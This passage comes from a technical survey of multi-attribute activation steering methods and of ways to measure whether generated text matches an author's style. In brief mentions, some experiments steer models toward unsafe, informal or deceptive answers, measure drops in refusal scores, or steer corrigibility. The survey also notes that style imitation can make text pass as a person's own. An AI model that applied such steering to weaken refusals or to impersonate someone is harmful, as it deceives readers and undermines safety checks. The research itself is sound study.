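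Dynamic Activation Composition sets the strength automatically. At each step, the method computes the model's probabilities for the next token twice, once without steering (p) and once with the attribute's vector at a strength of 2 (q). It keeps only the most probable tokens from each and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The strength for that step is then

α = the smaller of 2 and KL(p, q), where KL(p, q) = the sum over tokens of p × log(p/q)

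KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the only candidates for the first word are "Two" and "Due", with probabilities of 90% and 10% before steering and 10% and 90% after. The divergence is 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9 = 1.76, so the vector is added at nearly full strength. A few words later, the text is in Italian. If the unsteered model now gives an English word a probability of 5% and an Italian word 95%, and steering changes these to 2% and 98%, the divergence is 0.02 and steering practically stops.

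This is roughly what happened in the experiments, where strengths fell sharply after the first few tokens. When the researchers steered toward both a language and unsafe or informal answers, dynamic strengths usually gave the best balance between expressing both attributes and staying fluent. Worked examples in the prompt produced the right language but mostly failed to make the answers unsafe or informal.

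However, the formula tests each attribute separately, so it can't detect when two vectors oppose each other. It only reduces the number of tokens at which both are strong. Language and formality are also unlikely to conflict, which makes them an easy test. Habits of style might need steering for longer than a language does, because a model is more likely to continue in Italian after a few Italian words than to keep writing short sentences after a few short ones.

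### Gates and separate subspaces

Another way to keep vectors apart is to train the model's steering mechanism to recognise which tokens need which vector. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, illustrate this with the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?" The word "harmed" invites a biased answer, while "the" needs no correction. Their method, MAT-Steer, replaces the activation h with

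h' = h + G₁(h)v₁ + G₂(h)v₂ + …

where each attribute has a vector v and a gate G(h). The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that a small formula computes from the activation: a weighted sum of its numbers, plus a constant, squeezed into that range. A gate near 0 leaves the token alone, and a gate near 1 applies the whole vector. Afterwards the method rescales the activation to its original length.

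Training finds the vectors and the gates together by minimising a weighted sum of four terms:

- the distance between the steered activations of negative examples and the activations of positive examples, comparing the two sets as wholes so that the texts needn't come in pairs
- the size of the gates on positive examples, which need no correction
- the size of the gates on negative examples, so that few vectors act on any one token
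- the squared cosine between every two vectors, which pushes them toward being perpendicular

Making the vectors perpendicular may not help much. Two unit vectors with a cosine of −0.5 are 120 degrees apart. Turning each by 15 degrees toward the other makes them perpendicular, and their sum then moves the activation along each original direction by 0.71 instead of 0.5. But the new sum points in the same direction as the old one and is 1.4 times as long, so a higher steering strength would have had the same effect. Training can also turn the vectors out of the plane they share, so learned vectors may gain more.

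The MAT-Steer experiments suggest that choosing the right tokens to steer matters more than keeping the vectors perpendicular. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the full method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 49.9% to 61.9%. Accuracy was 59.7% without the term for perpendicular vectors, 58.1% without the term that limits gates on negative examples, and 57.4% without the term that protects positive examples. On a separate set of toxic and neutral texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 for toxic text and 0.08 for neutral text, while the gates for other attributes stayed at 0.14 or below.

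MAT-Steer also raised accuracy on tests of toxicity and bias, by 9.5 and 8.6 percentage points, and beat every other method tested on all three multiple-choice tests. On generated answers, which GPT-4o scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, it beat the best rival steering method 55.8% of the time, a much narrower lead. MAT-Steer also steers the tokens of the user's question, not the ones the model writes. That suits a question with a loaded word like "harmed", but an author's style appears in the output, and the question may contain nothing that would activate a style gate.

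Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, give each attribute a subspace instead of a single vector. A subspace is everything that can be reached by combining a few directions, as a flat floor is everything one can reach by combining north with east. Their method, MSRS, decides how many directions each attribute gets:

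1. Average the activations for each attribute and put the averages side by side in a matrix. Singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how much of the matrix it accounts for. Keep the fewest directions whose singular values make up at least 60% of the total. With singular values of 5, 3 and 2, for example, this means keeping two. These directions form a subspace that all the attributes share.
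2. Take all the activations for the first attribute and remove the part that lies in the shared subspace. Decompose the remainder in the same way and keep its leading directions as that attribute's private subspace.
3. Do the same for each further attribute, but also remove whatever lies in the private subspaces of earlier ones.

An attribute therefore gets more directions when its remainder varies in more ways. The order of the attributes also matters, since directions assigned to one attribute can't be used for a later one. The shared subspace is computed from average activations rather than from differences between contrasting texts, so it may partly reflect what all texts have in common.

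MSRS then trains a function that moves the activation within these subspaces:

h' = h + Rᵀ m(h) (Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are learned directions, so Rh is the activation's position along each of them. Wh + b is a learned target position, and m(h) gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1. An activation at 2 along some direction, with a target of 5 and a weight of 0.5, moves to 3.5. Training pulls the rows of R toward the directions found by decomposition. It also favors edits that mainly use the shared subspace and the private subspace of the attribute being steered.

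On Llama 3 8B Instruct, MSRS improved all the attributes that Jiang and colleagues measured. One TruthfulQA score rose from 45.6 to 56.3, accuracy on the bias test from 60.8% to 64.5%, and the coherence of generated answers from 3.41 to 3.96 out of 4. Inference-time intervention, an older method, did better on another TruthfulQA score (36.5 against 34.9 for MSRS), but it lowered the model's score for refusing unsafe requests from 0.49 to 0.28. MSRS raised that score to 0.53.

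MAT-Steer did much worse in these experiments than in its own paper. It raised the TruthfulQA score by 4 points, while Nguyen and colleagues reported a 12-point gain on the same score with a similar model. It also lowered the refusal score. Differences in models and tuning may explain the gap, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about any new method's lead over other methods.

### Following a classifier's gradient

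Gates and subspaces still give each attribute its own directions. K-Steering, by Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, uses a single classifier for all attributes. The researchers train a small neural network to identify, from an activation, which of a fixed list of attributes the text has. For each attribute the network computes a score, and steering follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation most improves the scores:

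h' = h − α∇L(h), where L = average score of the attributes to avoid − average score of the target attributes

If the classifier were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and the method would reduce to adding a fixed vector. With a non-linear classifier, the gradient depends on the activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers and an attribute's score is their product. At (1, 2) the gradient is (2, 1), so both numbers should increase to raise the score. At (−1, 2) it is (2, −1), so the first should increase and the second should decrease. A fixed vector would shift both activations in the same direction. With several target attributes, the gradient can in principle also give a direction that suits the combination, even if it isn't the sum of the directions for the separate attributes.

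To test this, the researchers made two datasets. ToneBank has questions that a model can answer in any of six tones, and DebateMix has questions for ten styles of argument. They compared K-Steering with the average of the CAA vectors, raising the strength of each method until the text was about to become incoherent. A second classifier, at the model's last layer, measured how much the probability of the target attributes rose. For OLMo 2 7B on ToneBank:

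| Tones at once | CAA | K-Steering | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The last column follows from the classifier's design. Its probabilities for the six tones sum to one, so three target tones can average at most 0.33, and they already average 0.17 before steering. Much of the apparent decline from one tone to three therefore comes from the measure rather than interference.

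K-Steering scored higher than CAA in most of these comparisons, though not for pairs of tones on Mistral 7B, where CAA scored 0.12 and K-Steering 0.09. The measure favours K-Steering, because the method works by raising a classifier's scores and is then scored by a classifier of the same design, trained on other data. A language model also judged the generated text in the 15 cases where the two methods differed most, and its verdict matched the classifier's in 10. For three attributes at once, it chose CAA in three cases out of five. In a smaller test on pairs of debate styles, the researchers steered at every layer instead of one, and neither method was clearly better.

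### Rotating the activation

Ghasemi and colleagues keep a direction for each attribute but turn the activation toward the target instead of adding to it. Their method, ORBIT, starts from contrastive pairs. The difference in means gives each attribute's main direction, and the largest remaining variation among the pairs gives a second one. ORBIT combines these directions for all the chosen attributes into a joint subspace and then takes the following steps at each token:

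1. For each attribute k, compute the dot product of the activation with the attribute's main direction, bₖ, scaled to length 1. If the result is negative, the token opposes the attribute, and its gate gₖ is the size of that negative number. Otherwise the gate is zero.
2. Add up the directions, each multiplied by its gate, and scale the sum to length 1. This gives the target direction t.
3. Split the activation into the part inside the joint subspace and the part outside it.
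4. Replace the inside part with a vector of the same length that points along t, and put the two parts back together.

Suppose activations have three numbers and two attributes have the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), ignoring their second directions for simplicity. The activation (−3, −4, 7) opposes both attributes, so the gates are 3 and 4 and the target direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The part of the activation inside the space spanned by the two directions, (−3, −4, 0), has length 5 and becomes (3, 4, 0). The steered activation is (3, 4, 7), which has the same length and third number as before. If every gate is zero, ORBIT leaves the token's activation unchanged, and if only one is active, it rotates the activation within that attribute's plane. An optional step adds a small push for attributes that are only weakly present.

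Directions can still conflict under rotation. If two attributes have a cosine of −0.5 and equal gates, the target direction has only half its length along each. Rotation does avoid adding a vector so long that it damages the text. The gates also give more weight to whichever attribute the token opposes more.

The researchers compared the methods on ToneBank, using five tones, and on their own TraitFactory, from which they used deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer showed the target attributes, from 0 to 10. These are the mean ratings for Llama 3.2 3B:

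| Dataset | Attributes at once | Unsteered | CAA | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank | 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| | 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| | 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| TraitFactory | 1 | 1.43 | 2.69 | 1.90 | 3.99 |
| | 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| | 3 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |

Ratings of unsteered text also rise with the number of attributes, so the useful comparisons are within each row. ORBIT had a large lead on personality traits and a small one on tones. With three tones at once, CAA scored slightly higher than ORBIT on the other two models.

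A mean can hide the failure of one attribute, so the researchers also report a geometric gain, which is the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes, with a minus sign unless every attribute improved. Changes of +4 and +1 give +2, while +4 and −1 give −2 even though their ordinary mean is positive. ORBIT's gain was positive on every model and dataset, although it was only 0.02 for three tones on Llama 3.2 3B. CAA's gain was negative for three tones on all three models. Even ORBIT often failed on individual texts. When steering two traits at once on Llama 3.2 3B, it improved 57% of the targeted traits, compared with 17% for K-Steering.

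K-Steering barely changed the ratings on TraitFactory here, although it outperformed CAA in its own paper. Part of ORBIT's advantage may come from where it intervenes. It rotates activations at every layer, and its authors think this is why it can steer resistant traits like deception. The additive methods are normally applied at one layer or a few, so the main comparison doesn't separate the benefit of rotation from the benefit of steering at more layers.

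### One attribute can need several directions

ORBIT still assumes that each attribute has roughly one main direction, whatever the model is writing about. *Curveball Steering* (2026) gives evidence against this. It clustered the activations of negative examples and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed substantially from the single vector computed from all the examples.

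The single vector is then a compromise. If the best direction is (1, 1) in one cluster and (1, −1) in another, the average is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. In either cluster, a push along the average moves the activation only 71% as far in the best direction as an equal push along that direction would, and it also makes a change that the text didn't need. *Curveball Steering* instead describes activations with a non-linear form of principal component analysis, so that both the direction and the size of the push depend on the activation. This usually worked better than a fixed vector, with exceptions such as steering a model to be more corrigible (more willing to accept correction).

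For style, this would mean the vector that shortens sentences in a complaint might not be the best one for a recipe. Someone with thousands of labelled texts could compute a vector for each kind of writing, but a few dozen emails from one person may not even cover the kinds of writing the assistant has to produce.

### What each method needs in advance

The methods differ a good deal in how much preparation they need.

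| Method | Examples | Training | To add an attribute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Activation Composition | contrasting examples for each attribute | none | compute another vector |
| MAT-Steer | positive and negative texts for each attribute, not necessarily paired | vectors and gates | train again |
| MSRS | texts for each attribute, with the desired outputs | directions, targets and weights | train again |
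| K-Steering | texts labelled with attributes from a fixed list | classifier | train again, though any combination from the list works at once |
| ORBIT | contrastive pairs for each attribute | none | compute another plane |

All five methods need named attributes and texts that show them, which nobody will have prepared for a new author. An experimenter could label the author's few texts "by this author", but that would treat the style as a single attribute. To steer parts of the style separately, the experimenter has to decide what they are and, for each one, find or write texts that lack it but otherwise resemble the author's. Dynamic Activation Composition and ORBIT could use the resulting pairs without any training, so the difficulty is only in making them. MAT-Steer, MSRS and K-Steering would also need retraining whenever an author had a habit they hadn't been trained on.

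The vectors for concise and expert answers come from separate sets of examples, while vectors for an author's tone, syntax and perspective would all come from the same few texts and would probably overlap. If five vectors of length 1 each have a cosine of 0.8 with the others, their sum has a component of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 along each one, so the risk is overshooting rather than cancellation. Making the vectors perpendicular would reduce the overlap, but it could also remove what the aspects have in common, which may be a large part of what makes the writing recognisable as one person's.

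## Measuring whether a text matches an author's style

Burrows's Delta works poorly on short texts because word frequencies are stable only over many words, and a rewritten Reddit comment may have only thirty words. To check whether steered output resembles the author's writing, Tran and colleagues instead use three style embeddings, called LUAR, StyleCAV and StyleDistance. A style embedding is a vector that a separate model computes from a text. Developers train the model so that texts by the same author or in the same style have embeddings with high cosine similarity. The three embeddings differ mainly in how their developers tried to keep a text's topic from affecting its vector.

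### LUAR, StyleCAV and StyleDistance

Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) introduced LUAR in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. During training, their model reads 32 tokens from each of up to 16 texts by one author and turns the whole collection into a vector of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. Each training batch has two collections from each of 128 authors. If z is the vector for one collection and z′ is the vector for the same author's other collection, training raises

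log [ exp(z · z′ / 0.01) / the sum of exp(z · zₖ / 0.01) over the other 255 collections ]

Each dot product here is a cosine, and dividing it by 0.01 gives small differences a large effect. If the same author's collection has a cosine of 0.60 and another author's has 0.50, the first term is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large as the second. LUAR therefore learns to rank the right author first, but the formula sets no target value for the cosine between two texts by the same person.

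The formula doesn't exclude topic either. LUAR relies on its training data to do that, using comments from one million Reddit users who have each written at least 100 and who write about many subjects. In tests, the model ranked collections of texts by their cosine similarity to an earlier collection, and succeeded if the right author was in the top eight. The model trained on Reddit succeeded 66% of the time on Reddit and 69% on Amazon reviews, which it had never seen. A model trained on Amazon reviews succeeded only 24% of the time on Reddit. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute part of this gap to topic. Weighted word counts alone identified 32% of Amazon reviewers but only 10% of Reddit users, so a model trained on reviews can identify many reviewers by learning what each person buys.

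In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues tested how much of LUAR's success comes from style. They automatically paraphrased one side of each comparison, which should change the style and keep the content. On Reddit, LUAR's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right author's position in the ranking) fell by 90%, from 0.263 to 0.026. The score for SBERT, an embedding trained to capture meaning, started much lower and fell by 40%. In another experiment, hiding nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs during training removed nearly half of all tokens but usually reduced accuracy only slightly. LUAR clearly uses style, but Wang and colleagues think it also retains some topic information, and they doubt that anyone can separate the two completely. Similarly, in *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis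 and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024), distances between authors in a fine-tuned LUAR correlated with differences in topic, and more strongly with differences in style.

StyleCAV controls topic through the choice of training examples. If texts by different authors come from unrelated discussions, as *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) explains, topic alone separates them and the model can learn topic. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) therefore took the contrasting text from the same conversation in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* Each of their 210,000 training examples has a Reddit comment A₁, another comment A₂ by the same user, and a reply B by somebody else in the same conversation as A₁. With d as the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), training reduces

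the larger of 0 and d(A₁, A₂) − d(A₁, B) + 0.5

If A₁ is 0.4 from A₂ and 0.7 from B, the loss is 0.2, and training adjusts the model until the gap between the two distances reaches 0.5. Topic does little to help the model separate B from A₁, because both are usually about the same thing.

With the conversation control, the embedding's performance depended much less on how the test pairs were chosen. When Wegmann and colleagues drew B at random, the embedding recognised same-author pairs with an AUC of 0.77 if the test also used random strangers, but only 0.58 if the strangers came from the same conversation. With the control, the two figures were 0.71 and 0.69. The control doesn't remove every difference in content, however. If one person in a conversation writes "my husband" and another writes "my wife", they are almost certainly different people, whatever their style.

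To see what the embedding had learned, the researchers sorted comments into seven clusters. In one cluster, 97% of comments had no final punctuation mark. In another, 90% used a curly apostrophe, compared with hardly any in the other clusters. Most of the comments that used a lower-case "i" for "I" were in a third cluster. These are real habits, but a system could imitate them without reproducing any of the ways the author builds a sentence or an argument. The researchers add that such habits are the easiest to spot by hand, so the embedding may well capture subtler ones too.

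Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *StyleDistance* that conversations control topic too loosely. In one of Wegmann and colleagues' training examples, the two comments by the same user both praise a Spider-Man game, while the stranger complains that there is no Android version. StyleDistance takes half its training data from Wegmann and colleagues and uses artificial examples for the other half. To make these, Patel and colleagues listed 40 features, such as active voice, contractions, sarcasm and emojis, and had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each, with one sentence in each pair using the feature and the other not. A training example might have two active sentences on different topics and a passive version of the first. The passive sentence shares its content with the first active sentence but differs in style, so the model has to ignore content to match the two active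 ones.

All three embeddings have been through a test that sets style against content. Take the anchor "gonna be late, sorry" and two candidates, "I apologise, but I will be late" and "dunno, ask him". An embedding passes if it places the anchor closer to the second candidate, which has the same informal style. In an easier version, content gives no clue to the right answer. These are the average accuracies that Patel and colleagues report over five features:

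| Embedding | Content gives no clue | Content points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, before any training on style | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| LUAR | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| StyleCAV | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance | 0.87 | 0.29 |

Guessing would give 0.5 in both columns, so when style and content conflict, all three embeddings match texts by content more often than by style. The test is hard because the wrong candidate often shares most of its words with the anchor, and a single sentence gives LUAR far less text than it was built for. Wegmann and colleagues report 0.42 rather than 0.22 for their own embedding, but nearly 90% of their test items concern formality or complexity, on which it does best. Patel and colleagues weight all five features equally.

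### Towards and Away

To score a rewrite, Tran and colleagues compare it with both the exemplar and the source text. If E(y), E(t) and E(x) are the embeddings of the output, the target author's exemplar and the source, then

Towards = (1 + cos(E(y), E(t))) / 2

Away = (1 − cos(E(y), E(x))) / 2

Higher is better for both. Away needs Towards beside it, because gibberish also moves away from the source.

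The formulas rescale cosines from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, which makes scores look higher than the cosines behind them. A Towards score of 0.5 is a cosine of zero, and a score of 0.66 is a cosine of 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32. The rescaling also halves the differences between systems, so scores of 0.66 and 0.65 correspond to cosines of 0.32 and 0.30. A gap that small may depend on a few people, because the 3,600 pairs of texts in Tran and colleagues' Reddit test come from just 15 source authors and 15 target authors.

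Even after converting a score to a cosine, we need baselines to judge whether it is high. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that a LUAR score needs two, the typical cosine between texts by the same author and between texts by different authors. *PersonalBench* (2026) measured both on blogs, combining five posts at a time. The average was 0.756 for the same author and 0.626 for different authors, which would be Towards scores of 0.88 and 0.81. A language model's imitations of the bloggers averaged between 0.484 and 0.508, depending on the method, so they were less similar to their targets than different bloggers were to each other.

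These baselines don't carry over to Reddit comments, since cosines depend on the genre and on how much text goes into each embedding, but they do show that a Towards score of 0.66 means little by itself. Away scores are also hard to interpret alone. The highest-scoring steered rewrites on Tran and colleagues' Reddit test had a LUAR Towards of 0.665 and an Away of 0.186, which correspond to cosines of 0.33 with the exemplar and 0.63 with the source. The rewrites may have kept too much of the source's style, or their similarity to the source may just reflect the content that a rewrite is supposed to keep.

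### Checking meaning and copying

Tran and colleagues use two measures of whether a rewrite keeps the source's meaning. The first is the cosine between the SBERT embeddings of the two texts. It detects a change of subject but can miss a small change that reverses the message, since "The committee approved the plan" and "The committee rejected the plan" share a topic and nearly all their words. The second uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, and applies it in both directions. If the source is "The committee rejected the plan because it cost too much" and the rewrite is "The committee rejected the plan", the rewrite follows from the source but not the reverse, so the missing reason lowers the score.

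SBERT embeddings capture some style. When Wang and colleagues paraphrased Amazon reviews, SBERT's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.165 to 0.069. A rewrite in a very different style may therefore lose some SBERT similarity even if its meaning is unchanged.

Tran and colleagues use ROUGE to detect copying. It measures how many words or word sequences two texts share, and they compute it between the output and the exemplar, so a low score means little copying. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the exemplar is "the chain slipped again so I swore at it" and the output is "the invoice was late again so I swore at it", that series is the seven words "the … again so I swore at it". ROUGE-L is usually calculated as twice the length of the series divided by the total number of words in both texts, which here gives 14/19 = 0.74.

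The usual form of the score detects copying poorly when the exemplar is much longer than the output. A 20-word output copied entirely from a 400-word exemplar scores only 40/420, or about 0.10. For short rewrites, a better check would be the share of the output's words that also appear in the same order in the exemplar.

### How much of a score is topic?

Topic leakage occurs when a text's subject matter affects a score meant to measure style. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, where models write the abstract of a scientific paper from an outline, in the style of a given author. To score the abstracts, they fine-tuned a small language model to recognise 203 authors and used its internal vectors as embeddings. A classifier uses these embeddings to find the three reference abstracts closest to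 a new one. It assigns the new abstract to the author who wrote at least two of the three, or to the author of the closest if all three have different authors.

They then varied the paper and the writer separately. The last column shows how often the classifier named the target author.

| Whose paper | Who wrote the abstract | Named the target author |
|---|---|---|
| the target author's | the target author | 53.2% |
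| the target author's | a fine-tuned model, given the target author's abstracts as examples | 49.8% |
| the target author's | a model with no information about the author | 31.0% |
| someone else's | the fine-tuned model, given the target author's abstracts as examples | 0.3% |
| someone else's | a model with no information about the author | 0.0% |
| random guess | | 0.5% |

A model given no information about the author still scored 31.0%, about 60 times the rate of guessing. It had the right subject matter, and many researchers write about the same subject for years. Replacing the author's wording lowered the score by 22.2 percentage points, but this drop doesn't measure style alone. The model has a register of its own, which may move an abstract away from every human author. Some of the author's phrases may also have remained in the outline, which the same model had written from the full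 paper.

The 0.3% could mean either that the classifier can't recognise an author on an unfamiliar subject or that the fine-tuned model can't reproduce the author's style on one. Popp and colleagues say that their test can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to test the classifier on abstracts that the same people really wrote outside their usual fields. If it failed to recognise those too, the classifier would explain at least part of the result.

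Scores can fall below 31.0% or exceed 53.2%, so these figures are not strict bounds for no style and perfect style. A model that saw three of the author's abstracts in its prompt scored 28.1%, lower than the model that saw none. Popp and colleagues suggest that following the instruction to imitate made the text's register more generic. The 53.2% figure measures how well the classifier recognises real abstracts. A system that exaggerated an author's favourite terms, or reused phrases from the reference abstracts, could produce text that is easier to recognise than the author's own.

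On 328 authors whom neither the models nor the classifier had seen in training, real abstracts scored 41.5% and abstracts written without information about the author scored 22.9%. In both groups, abstracts on the right topic but in the wrong style scored more than half as high as real ones, so Popp and colleagues use the scores only to rank methods.

Even a ranking does not show whether a gain is specific to the author. A steering vector that made the model's abstracts more like human abstracts in general could raise the score for every author. Ruling this out requires comparing each output with another author's writing as well. *PersonalBench* did this for its imitations of bloggers and found an average LUAR similarity of 0.497 with the intended author and 0.459 with another. The intended author scored higher on average, but the AUC was only 0.632. Popp and colleagues did not run this control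 and list its absence as a limitation.

### Other ways to raise a score

A model can score well on style similarity by copying the exemplar. When Tran and colleagues told Llama to imitate the exemplar, its rewrites of Reddit comments reached a LUAR Towards of 0.849, far above every other method. But the rewrites were also 23 times as long as the source and had a ROUGE-L of 0.591 with the exemplar, because the model had mostly copied it. Their SBERT similarity to the source was only 0.293.

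Length can raise a score without any copying, because more text gives an embedding more evidence. On the blog data in *PersonalBench*, LUAR told same-author from different-author pairs with an AUC of 0.76 on single posts and 0.96 on groups of five. Wang and colleagues give the example that one sentence can hardly reveal whether somebody writes numbers as words or digits. If one system outscores another with texts four times as long, part of its lead may come from length. Cutting all outputs to the same length before scoring would remove that advantage, but it would also remove any features of the author's style that appear at the end of a text.

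A system also has an advantage if its developers used the embedding that grades it. For example, the developers of TinyStyler, a small model trained for style transfer, used embeddings trained in the same way as StyleCAV to tell the model which style to write in and to select its training examples. In Tran and colleagues' comparison, TinyStyler scores higher than their steering method on StyleCAV but lower than the Qwen version of that method on LUAR, as one would expect if its StyleCAV score is inflated. The steering method has some of the same advantage, because Tran and colleagues chose which aspects of style to combine based on development data results, with StyleCAV as one of their main measures.

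Agreement among the three embeddings is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be, because their training data is related. LUAR and StyleCAV were both trained on Reddit data, and half of StyleDistance's training data comes from StyleCAV's training set.

Older evaluations often use ROUGE in the opposite way. They compare the output with a text the author wrote on the same subject and count a high score as good. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) object in *Catch Me If You Can?* that this measures shared content rather than style. Suppose the author wrote "The panel binned the scheme because it cost a packet." The plain sentence "The panel rejected the scheme because it cost too much" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 against it. "The panel scrapped the project as it cost a bomb" sounds more like the author but scores 0.6.

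*Catch Me If You Can?* uses four measures instead, each of which the researchers first checked on human writing by 400 people:

| Measure | Result on human writing, by genre |
|---|---|
| A classifier names the author among its top five guesses | 80 to 96% |
| A second classifier decides correctly whether two texts have the same author | 88 to 91% |
| Counts of word types and other stylistic features are closest to the right author's | 69 to 82% |
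| A detector of machine-written text accepts the text as human | 99 to 100% |

The feature counts are the least accurate measure but the easiest to interpret. The second classifier's accuracy may overstate how well it judges imitations, because it compares each imitation with the original text whose summary the model worked from. The two texts share content, so topic leakage could make a match more likely.

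### Human judges

Readers seem the natural authority on whether a text sounds like somebody, but untrained readers are poor at judging the style of strangers. In the human evaluation for *AuthorMix* (2026), raters choosing between two options on style agreed with each other 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.11. Measures of this kind are roughly

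(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here gives 0.06/0.50 = 0.12. The same raters reached 0.32 on whether a rewrite had kept the meaning.

Alpha can be low even when raters aren't guessing, if they mostly prefer the same system. Suppose two raters each prefer one system 90% of the time. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, so if they agree on 84%, alpha is only 0.11. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) reports a similar case, in which raters chose which of two rewrites sounded more like the writer of the original post. Alpha was 0.103, but one system won at a similar rate on nearly every item. Another measure, designed for such lopsided data, gave 0.303, which is still only fair agreement. Raters agreed more when the two rewrites differed more in style, though the correlation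 was weak (0.17).

Judges do much better when they know what to look for. Patel and colleagues asked students whether a sentence had a particular feature, such as active voice, and the students were right 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.55. *GENIE* (2026), which measures how novel a text is, reports an alpha of 0.53 for similarity of style. Its four annotators were experienced, followed a written rubric and had passed a trial round. Neither task is quite the same as recognising an individual author, who may share most features with thousands of others.

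*HyperStyler* (2026) screened its judges on their ability to recognize authorship. Candidates saw five texts by each of two authors and had to say which author had written another text. They had to answer three such questions correctly, which guessing would achieve one time in eight. Those who passed then read eight texts by a target author and chose whether the source or the rewrite was more likely to be that author's work. Comparing the rewrite with the source is more informative than comparing two systems, since one system can beat another when neither sounds like the author.

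Tran and colleagues asked judges to choose between two systems. The judges read an exemplar and two rewrites in random order, and could also answer "tie" or "neither". They separately chose which rewrite better kept the source's meaning. The study used 70 items with three judgments each. The researchers picked the shortest items to save reading time, which is understandable, but these items also give judges the least evidence of style.

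Even one person's judgments of style may not be stable. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) retested its annotators after a month and found that their preferences about content were fairly consistent (agreement of 0.736), but their preferences about style were less so. Automatic measures generally agreed poorly with these human judgments. Although ROUGE-L has critics, it agreed with the annotators better than a combination of several measures did. One possible reason is that readers, like ROUGE-L, are influenced by shared content.

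### Language models as judges

A language model can judge thousands of pairs of texts, and on some questions it is very accurate. Popp and colleagues used one to check whether an abstract and an introduction came from the same paper, and it made 18 mistakes in 2,464 cases. But when asked about quality rather than style, the same model preferred abstracts generated without information about the author to the author's real ones 97.9% of the time. The researchers had asked twice with the order swapped to cancel any preference for the first or second position. They attribute the high rate to a known tendency of model judges to favour machine-written text, and draw conclusions only from differences between systems. *Catch Me If You Can?* warns that a model may also favour its own output, which is a reason to choose a judge from a different model family than the writer, as *PersonalBench* does.

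The evidence on style is mixed. In *GENIE*, the model judge's similarity ratings correlated with the human consensus at about 0.6. In *PersonalBench*, however, the model judge and LUAR gave different results on the same texts. The judge listed five yes-or-no traits for each author, then counted how many of them each imitation had. The share of traits present rose from 38% for the baseline to 54% for a method that first extracts a profile of the author. The methods' LUAR scores barely differed, with only 0.024 between the lowest and the highest.

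Both results can be right, because a model can add the traits a judge is able to describe, such as a fondness for rhetorical questions, without changing its usual function words and sentence patterns. A prompt can request those traits too, and they may be enough for someone who wants emails that colleagues will accept as theirs. A whistleblower who wants to pass for another writer also has to match that writer's function words and sentence patterns, because software can count them.

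## Representing an author by a single direction

The simplest way to steer toward an author is to treat their style as one attribute, like sentiment, and compute one vector for it. This requires other text to contrast with the author's. StyleVector, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), contrasts the author's answers to prompts with a language model's answers to the same prompts.

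### How StyleVector works

The method starts from a person's history, which is a set of prompts xᵢ and the texts yᵢ that the person wrote in response. For a journalist, the prompts could be articles and the texts their headlines. The steps are:

1. Give each past prompt to a general-purpose language model and keep its answer ŷᵢ. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo and treated its answers as neutral, meaning that they have the content the prompt asks for but none of the person's style.
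2. Run the base model on the prompt followed by the real text, and record the activation of the last token at a chosen layer. Do the same for the prompt followed by the neutral answer.
3. Subtract the neutral activation from the real one and average over all n texts in the history: s = (1/n) × the sum of [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)].
4. When the model answers a new prompt, add αs at the same layer to the activation of every token it generates.

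The method is contrastive activation addition with the person's own texts as the positive examples. Tests on validation data determine the layer and the steering strength α for each task. Layers from about the fifteenth onwards worked best. A negative α pushed the output so far from the person's texts that it scored worse than unsteered output.

The last token's activation reflects the whole text, but it also depends on what that token is. If a journalist never ends a headline with a full stop and GPT-3.5 always does, every difference between their activations will include the effect of the full stop, and so will the vector.

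### Mean difference, logistic regression and principal component

Besides the average in step 3, Zhang and colleagues tried two other ways to get a vector from the recorded activations. One was logistic regression, which fits a linear classifier to separate real texts from neutral ones and uses the direction in which the classifier's probability of "real" rises fastest. The other was the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which the differences have the largest mean square, whatever their sign.

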